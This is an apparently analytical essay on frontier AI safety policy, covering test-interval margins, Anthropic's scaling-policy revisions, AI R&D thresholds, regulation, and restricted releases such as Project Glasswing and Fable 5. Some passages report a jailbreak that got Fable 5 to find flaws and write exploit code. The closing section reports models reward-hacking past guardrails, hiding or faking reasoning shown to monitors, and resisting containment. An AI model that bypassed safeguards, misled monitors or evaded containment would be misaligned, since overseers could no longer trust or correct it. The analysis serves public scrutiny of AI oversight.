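Suppose a developer tests every six months and clears any model if the danger level is at least 1.8 times the model's score. If scores double every 7 months, the best model will only just have reached the danger level by the next test. If scores double every 3.6 months, the best model's score will be about 1.75 times the danger level by then. To keep the 1.8-fold margin sufficient at this faster pace, the developer would have to test every $6 \times 3.6/7 \approx 3.1$ months.

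The margin also has to cover the time it takes to build safeguards. If that takes $L$ months, the factor becomes $2^{(T+L)/d}$. In an invented example, models become dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, tests happen every six months and safeguards take three months to build. Work on safeguards then has to start when a model's measured time horizon reaches 41 hours at the slower pace, or 18 hours at the faster one.

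Allowing for measurement error lowers the trigger further, from 18 hours to about 8, because METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded 8 hours in February 2026, with a measured horizon of about 12 hours. If that measurement was right, a developer using the 8-hour trigger would have acted 11 months before a model reached a 100-hour horizon at the faster pace, or 21 months before at the slower one. Acting that early may be worth it for a catastrophic risk, but managers who see several such alarms come to nothing will probably start to ignore them.

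This also doesn't account for sudden jumps in capability. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, and covering another jump of that size at the faster pace would require multiplying the safety margin by a further 2.6.

The calculation assumes that danger scales with the measured quantity, so that a model twice as far below the threshold is one doubling further from being dangerous. This is often false. A developer that measured its margin by completed attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network would have seen a seemingly comfortable margin disappear between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In biology, a threshold based on written test scores might instead trigger long before the danger it stands for. Models had already beaten experts on written tests when the one large laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices.

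Time horizons may also lose their meaning as they get longer. Ajeya Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that people can split a month of work into parts much more easily than an hour of work. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, she suggests, teams of them might make continuous progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a big project well is itself a long task. But to the extent that it does, a model with an 80-hour time horizon could be much closer to handling a 1,000-hour project than that figure suggests.

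### Anthropic's move away from fixed intervals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests that left a sixfold safety margin below each capability threshold. The margin was measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic had to repeat the tests at least every three months.

An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) can be used to calculate how long such a buffer lasts. Anthropic supposes that effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal rate and five at the doubled rate. A developer that tested every six months would therefore test in time at the normal rate but too late at the doubled one. A schedule based on growth, such as testing at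 every fourfold increase in effective compute, adjusts automatically. Tests would occur every 7.6 months at the normal rate and every 3.8 months at the doubled rate, although testers would then have half as long to do the same work.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept a fourfold trigger for testing but extended the time limit from three months to six and dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer. It said that the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how wide a buffer should be.

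Experience seems to have contributed. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, that some lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged that these problems had created minimal risk at most.

At the recent pace, the margin calculation implies testing about every three months, an interval Anthropic abandoned because it couldn't test properly that often. One possible solution is to run quick automated tests frequently and slower, more thorough ones a few times a year. However, quick tests work only while models still fail some of them, and Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests.

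In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that ruling out that threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgement alone, it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly stronger frontier model.

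Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Models had clearly come near some thresholds, but Anthropic often couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
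- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its own uncertainty made that case weak, and US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

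GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that unconditional promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It later clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

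One objection is that the thresholds were binding because of the promise to pause. A company that loosens a rule as its models approach the limit also gives people less reason to trust its next rule. And ambiguous tests don't have to lead to a looser policy. In May 2025, Anthropic responded to the same kind of uncertainty by turning on its stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, and it later described the cost as reasonable.

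The argument from cost and competition is stronger. Precaution under uncertainty is easy to accept when it means adding filters, but much harder when it means stopping work until security reaches a level that nobody can yet achieve. If Anthropic had kept the old wording, it might well have had to either break its promise or define the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them. Anthropic itself mentions the second option and says it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Still, it did not have to choose between an impossible standard and no binding standard at all.

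### What the developers' policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was Anthropic's newest listed version on 2 December. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it revised substantially in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025. They differ in what sets off an assessment and in what happens afterwards:

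| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | A risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable public model or riskier internal one | Plans to release a frontier model, or a large advance in an agent, including one for internal use | Regular "early warning" tests of the strongest models, with alert levels below each threshold |
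| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and delay only in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development too at "Critical" | A response plan, then a reviewed safety case before release and before some large-scale internal use |

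Google DeepMind's alert levels are the closest of these to an explicit safety margin, since they are meant to trigger before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's two levels instead set different duties for different degrees of danger. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the critical level in cybersecurity, and the 2025 rules call for safeguards at that level before a model is finished.

Anthropic's schedule of three to six months applies to the company as a whole, not to each model. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days, so this deadline is much tighter than the regular one. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines this, which may be some time after staff begin using the model.

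At all three companies, executives or internal bodies make the decision, and no outsider can veto it. Anthropic adds a check on the argument that a company in a race would find most tempting, which is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If it relies largely on that argument to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve.

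Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what its rivals do. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. The policy requires no delay in a close race where some rivals lack strong safeguards. A pause by one company would do the least good in that situation, though the danger is also likely to be greatest then. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

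### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for research is based on the pace of AI progress. In the February 2026 version, a model would cross it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

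Anthropic said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes about ten times as much research labour, whereas Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity boost. Anthropic might therefore already have crossed a threshold based on productivity, though it was still some way from one based on progress.

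Version 3.4 sets out two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
- The new rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models.
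- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The last condition reflects a decision Anthropic made in July. If progress from other sources slows and AI makes up the difference, the overall rate could stay constant but be twice what it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because such a trend might simply continue. The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, which the company acknowledges has been hard to put into measurable terms.

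The first condition is stricter than it looks. METR's figures are a doubling in the rate of progress, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. On those figures, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, and the actual rate is only 1.67 times that. Satisfying the condition would take 2.4 times the old rate, which is twice the rate without AI. If AI had caused half of the increase, the required rate would be 3 times the old one.

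Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But she summarises the rule as a comparison with the fastest earlier rate, which is only its second condition. METR's two figures are too rough to prove her wrong, and she may well be right about the spirit of the rule, but a doubling caused partly by hiring or computing power does not meet the rule as worded.

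### How Anthropic came to meet the threshold

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

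METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so the public wording was technically accurate but made the result sound more reassuring than it was. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

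The policy did not require this review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. METR saw the private version as part of its wider assessment of acceleration. In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was nevertheless not slowing development broadly.

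*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through Anthropic's securities filings. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

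One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic made the statement about its research, which is the more important one, in a paragraph of a prospectus, and Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

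Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research projects and systematic checks of its models for dangerous tendencies. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This addresses a risk Anthropic describes in the filing, that it could lose sight of processes that then become hard for any group of people to understand and control. Because the system relies partly on AI models to monitor other AI models, its value depends on how reliable those monitors are.

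It is less clear whether the threshold has triggered Anthropic's stricter procedural duties. The policy requires an external review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If no existing model has crossed it, this requirement may not apply until a later model does. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead also covers models it "will imminently develop", so that promise could already apply. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models it covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

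### Acting on a forecast

The main benefit of acting on expected progress is more time to prepare. Benchmark scores lag behind research. By the time a new model's score shows a faster trend, the research behind that model is over and the next model is probably in training. If a faster trend takes six months to confirm and safeguards take a year to build, a developer that waits for confirmation will have its safeguards ready about 18 months after the trend changed.

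A forecast doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth acting on. Suppose that acting unnecessarily costs $c$ and that failing to act in time costs $\ell$. If the danger has probability $p$, acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + \ell}$$

If acting too late does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile once the danger is more than about 9% likely. Better record-keeping and security are useful even if the forecast is wrong, so the probability needed to justify them is very low. A long halt in training does much more harm if the forecast is wrong, so it requires a correspondingly better forecast. This is a good reason to require the least burdensome measures on the basis of expected progress and to ask for stronger evidence before requiring more burdensome ones.

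The main drawback of a rule based on forecasts is that outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check a test. Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, so readers know what the company decided but can't assess most of the evidence. Such a rule also leaves the company a lot of discretion, since it could put off a burdensome duty just by forecasting slightly less progress.

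In this case Anthropic used that discretion to declare the threshold met, which counts in its favour, though its motives were probably mixed. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks, and the claim that its AI is speeding up its research also appeals to investors.

### The record of trend forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher because recent growth seemed faster.

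METR published its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 the next month, and Planned Obsolescence put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. Only one more doubling in ten months would have brought it to Cotra's median. Even the old 7-month doubling time would have brought it to about 32 hours by December, and a 3.5-month doubling time to about 87. Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours, more than four times her January median. That change was larger than the spread of her original range, whose top was only 2.7 times its bottom.

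She didn't treat the 12 hours as exact, but Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. She therefore found it implausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

The error in the January forecast is hard to measure. In May, Mythos Preview reached a range where METR no longer gives precise estimates because, according to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Within four months, the bottom of the forecast's range had proved too low, but nobody could measure whether the leading model had passed 24 hours or 100. A safety margin based on such a forecast needs a test that still works at the predicted level.

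Other forecasters had also considered slower growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that put the recent trend at about tenfold growth a year, plotted a possible return to 7-month doublings by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. METR later estimated a speedup of about 2 times for Anthropic, which is well above that range but includes causes other than AI.

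These failed forecasts all underestimated progress, but they are not a random sample, since people tend to write about forecasts that fail badly. The coding forecast that the Frontier Model Forum cites was slightly too high for most leading models, and Epoch AI's straight-line extrapolations have a good record. Forecasts seem to be most accurate over a few months on a broad index of released models, and least accurate when the trend is changing, which is when developers most need them.

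Forecasts of capability thresholds are even harder to score. *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that AI could help experts develop new biological weapons from late 2026, and novices from early 2028. When those dates arrive, people may still disagree about whether the forecasts were right, because the tests are ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's. It could take years to find out that a forecast about a biological threshold was wrong, whereas a time-horizon forecast can be proved wrong within a month.

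### Legal duties to forecast and reassess

Governments have started to turn parts of these policies into law. Anthropic says company frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. All three call for developers to publish or maintain plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes furthest on forecasting. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They define tiers of risk, based partly on capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

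The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, the limits of safeguards and improvements in a model after its assessment. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, such as a length of time or an amount of training compute. Combining lighter tests with full assessments is a sensible answer to the problem Anthropic had with its three-month schedule, as long as the lighter tests remain hard enough.

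A signatory generally has to update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the frontier can advance 3.2-fold between updates. The lighter tests and the new reports for new models therefore have to catch most of the change.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish a risk assessment summary before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law does not require them to forecast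 when a model will reach a threshold. New York's act also relies on published frameworks.

California can penalize a developer that breaks its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because precise triggers and deadlines are easier to violate than flexible wording. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the research threshold, as voluntary. The plans tied to that threshold could therefore be harder for a state to enforce than the commitments in the compliance framework.

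## Restricting who can use a new model

A developer whose model comes near a dangerous level of ability can also limit who uses it. The developer first gives the model to chosen users, such as companies that maintain widely used software, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in that software before attackers have a comparable model. Everyone else gets the model later, or gets a version with the dangerous ability blocked. The developer assumes that the ability will spread anyway and tries to control only who has it first.

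Restricting access to a new model helps only if the chosen users' head start lasts long enough for them to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them, and if they actually do that work. Installation matters as much as the fix because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated.

The developer must also keep the model from leaking, which gets harder as more people have access. If each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of an intruder getting into its account, the chance of at least one intrusion within six months is 26% with 50 organisations and 70% with 200. The developer can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft, but if someone steals the model's trained parameters, the developer permanently loses control over who can use the model.

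### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried an early form of restricted release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It announced the model in February but published only the smallest version, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion about how researchers should publish such models.

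| Month in 2019 | Version published (number of parameters) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and gave a few outside research groups early access to the larger versions. When it published the full model, it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, readers had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI considered its detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's output, too unreliable to use alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

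The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation fits better, since no obvious wave of misuse followed the full release either. The head start was also short, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that the cloud computing cost about $50,000.

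GPT-2 was poorly suited to giving selected users a head start. They could study the danger of convincing fake text but not remove much of it, because no fix makes readers immune to such text. The approach suits cybersecurity better, because a software flaw is gone once every copy of the program has the fix.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on cybersecurity grounds, although no threshold in its policy required it to. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the model for risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from cyberattacks. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and it expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

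The thresholds described in the previous section therefore did not cover the danger that Anthropic itself considered decisive. Anthropic acted on that danger at its own discretion, but a company with that discretion could also choose to release a model, so this case offers limited reassurance about the next danger that isn't on the list.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who got the model instead. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It gave another $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report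 within 90 days.

An update published on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave the first results. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's comparison is the most useful because the organisation and the product stayed the same, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

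Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62%. If the unchecked flaws are similar, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious.

Flaws were fixed much more slowly than they were found. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported, or 6%. Its count must include less serious flaws. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so the share was bound to rise, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

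Companies fixing their own code did better. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that, for many defenders, having people available to check and install fixes mattered more than the strongest model. The restriction gave defenders a head start in finding flaws, but they could use only part of it.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for approved users

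In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

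Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, released on the same day. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they detect a dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Other classifiers look for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model or to use Claude to build frontier models. Mythos 5 was released without the cybersecurity safeguards, at first only to Glasswing partners.

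The public got most of the new model's abilities, but not the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold its predecessor. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. This helps explain the reversal, because Anthropic had to show only that the classifiers could keep users away from Mythos-level hacking, not that such hacking had become safe to release.

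The main evidence came from attempts to get past the classifiers. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for a wide range of dangerous requests. One outside tester found that Fable 5 refused every single-message request for help with a cyberattack, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic thought preventing all of them was probably impossible and aimed to make them slow and expensive to find. It also began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks.

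This is decent evidence, though the timing is odd. That much testing takes more than a week, so the safeguards must have been largely built when Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop them. Perhaps Anthropic hadn't yet decided they were good enough. Either way, outsiders who relied on the 2 June statement would have expected a much longer wait.

The safeguards also block a lot of harmless work. Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. If the rate were 5% and one session in 10,000 were a real attack, the classifiers would flag 500 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 499 of those would be harmless. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most questions about biology and chemistry, including ordinary ones.

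The first serious challenge came within three days, when the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both versions for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

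Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Comparing models in this way is the right test, but Anthropic ran it itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

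Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged ordinary coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

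By November, Anthropic had made the exception a regular product. In October, it opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same division, in which anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

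Keeping restricted models separate from generally available ones is getting harder, because cheaper models acquire the same skills. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, from the company's cheaper, general-purpose line, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test. Mythos 5.1, a recent restricted model, scored 61.7%. A developer that restricts an ability therefore has to keep adding safeguards to its cheaper models.

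### How long the head start lasts

The most important lead is over the first comparable model released without strong safeguards, which will probably be open-weight. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend on the test. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago proprietary models had reached the same scores as open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons.

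The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

These figures measure past lags, while a restriction depends on how long others will take to catch up from now on. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 doublings at the closed models' pace, and open-weight models would make the same progress in $0.8 \times 3.9 \approx 3.1$ months. The two doubling times are uncertain, but if open-weight models are improving faster, a lag measured today overstates how long they will take to catch up.

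Mythos Preview may have had a longer lead than usual, because it was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. If open-weight models needed those five months on top of the usual 6 to 7, they would match it about a year after its announcement. Anthropic made a similar estimate in June, when it expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was much closer, since its GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview and could also complete one of AISI's simulated attacks.

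Defenders can't spend the whole lead searching. In Anthropic's experience, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the software industry usually allows about 45 more days for people to install a patch before it publishes the details. That comes to about two months:

$$\text{useful searching time} = \text{lead} - \text{time to patch and install}$$

A lead of 6.5 months leaves about 4.5 months for searching, while a lead of 93 days leaves one month. Even the longer lead may be too short for open-source software. Maintainers would have to fix 150 serious flaws a week to get through all of the roughly 3,900 within six months, and 150 is twice the total they had fixed by 22 May.

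### How quickly the ability becomes cheap

An ability can also spread because it gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a task costs $c_0$ today, its cost after $t$ months is

$$c_0 \times 13^{-t/12}$$

The cost halves about every 3.2 months. Suppose that finding and exploiting a flaw in a well-defended program costs $10,000 in computing when a model first manages it:

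| Months later | Cost of the same attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $5,300 |
| 6 | $2,800 |
| 12 | $770 |
| 18 | $210 |
| 24 | $60 |

At first, only a government or a well-funded gang would attempt this attack against many targets. A criminal willing to spend $500 on each target could afford it after 14 months. When open-weight models catch up after 6.5 months, the attack costs about a quarter of its original price, so many people gain the ability to carry it out and can afford to do so at nearly the same time.

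The 13-fold figure is an average, and the rate for a single ability can differ from it a lot. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. Anthropic's prices fell more slowly. A million input tokens cost $25 with Mythos Preview and $8 with Mythos 5.2 seven months later, roughly a threefold drop, compared with 4.5-fold at the average rate. But the newer model is more capable, so the cost of doing what Mythos Preview could do has probably fallen further than the price of a token.

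High prices may not have protected anyone from cyberattacks for long. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attack on AISI's hardest simulated network used about $50 of computing. When an attack is that cheap from the start, the main barriers are the developer's safeguards and its limits on who can use the model.

### Marketing, favoured firms and rivals

Sceptics say that calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and they said much the same about GPT-2. Anthropic did gain publicity, and it was selling a general version of a similar model two months later. The $100 million in credits was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, since Anthropic sets its own prices. But the company could profit from the announcement and still be right about the danger. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary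 to me". Mozilla's repairs and AISI's tests are better evidence because they don't depend on trusting Anthropic's publicity. OpenAI had much less evidence of this kind for GPT-2 in 2019.

Another objection is that restricted access favours large firms. The launch partners included several of the richest companies in the world, and they had months of access to a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. The best reply is that their software runs on billions of devices, so a single fix at Apple or Microsoft also protects people outside the programme. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also limited partners to security work, which reduces their commercial advantage.

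That reply works less well for organisations that run their own unusual systems, such as a regional hospital or a water company. Anthropic's June expansion brought in some organisations from those industries. But the company estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the strongest cybersecurity tools, and it had admitted about 200, or at most about one in a thousand. Expanding access helps more defenders but also makes a leak more likely, and no choice of partners fully avoids this trade-off.

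People also object that rivals will release similar models anyway, and the GPT-2 copy shows why. For Glasswing, this is the reason to hurry, because a head start is useful only if others will eventually catch up. Still, a restriction can't be permanent, and the objection is strongest when the lead is shorter than the roughly two months a repair takes. But rivals don't always release their models immediately, and OpenAI restricted both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight developers can't restrict access this way because they can't choose who uses a model after they publish it.

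### The strongest models stay inside

The most serious objection to restricting access is that a company can keep using a model it withholds from everyone else. Outsiders then have far fewer chances to find its faults. Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within days because they could use the model, while METR's staff had only test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models.

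In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI had described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

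The sources gave technical reasons for their doubts. More capable models were better at reward hacking, which included bypassing safety guardrails. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. In internal tests, some were difficult or impossible to contain.

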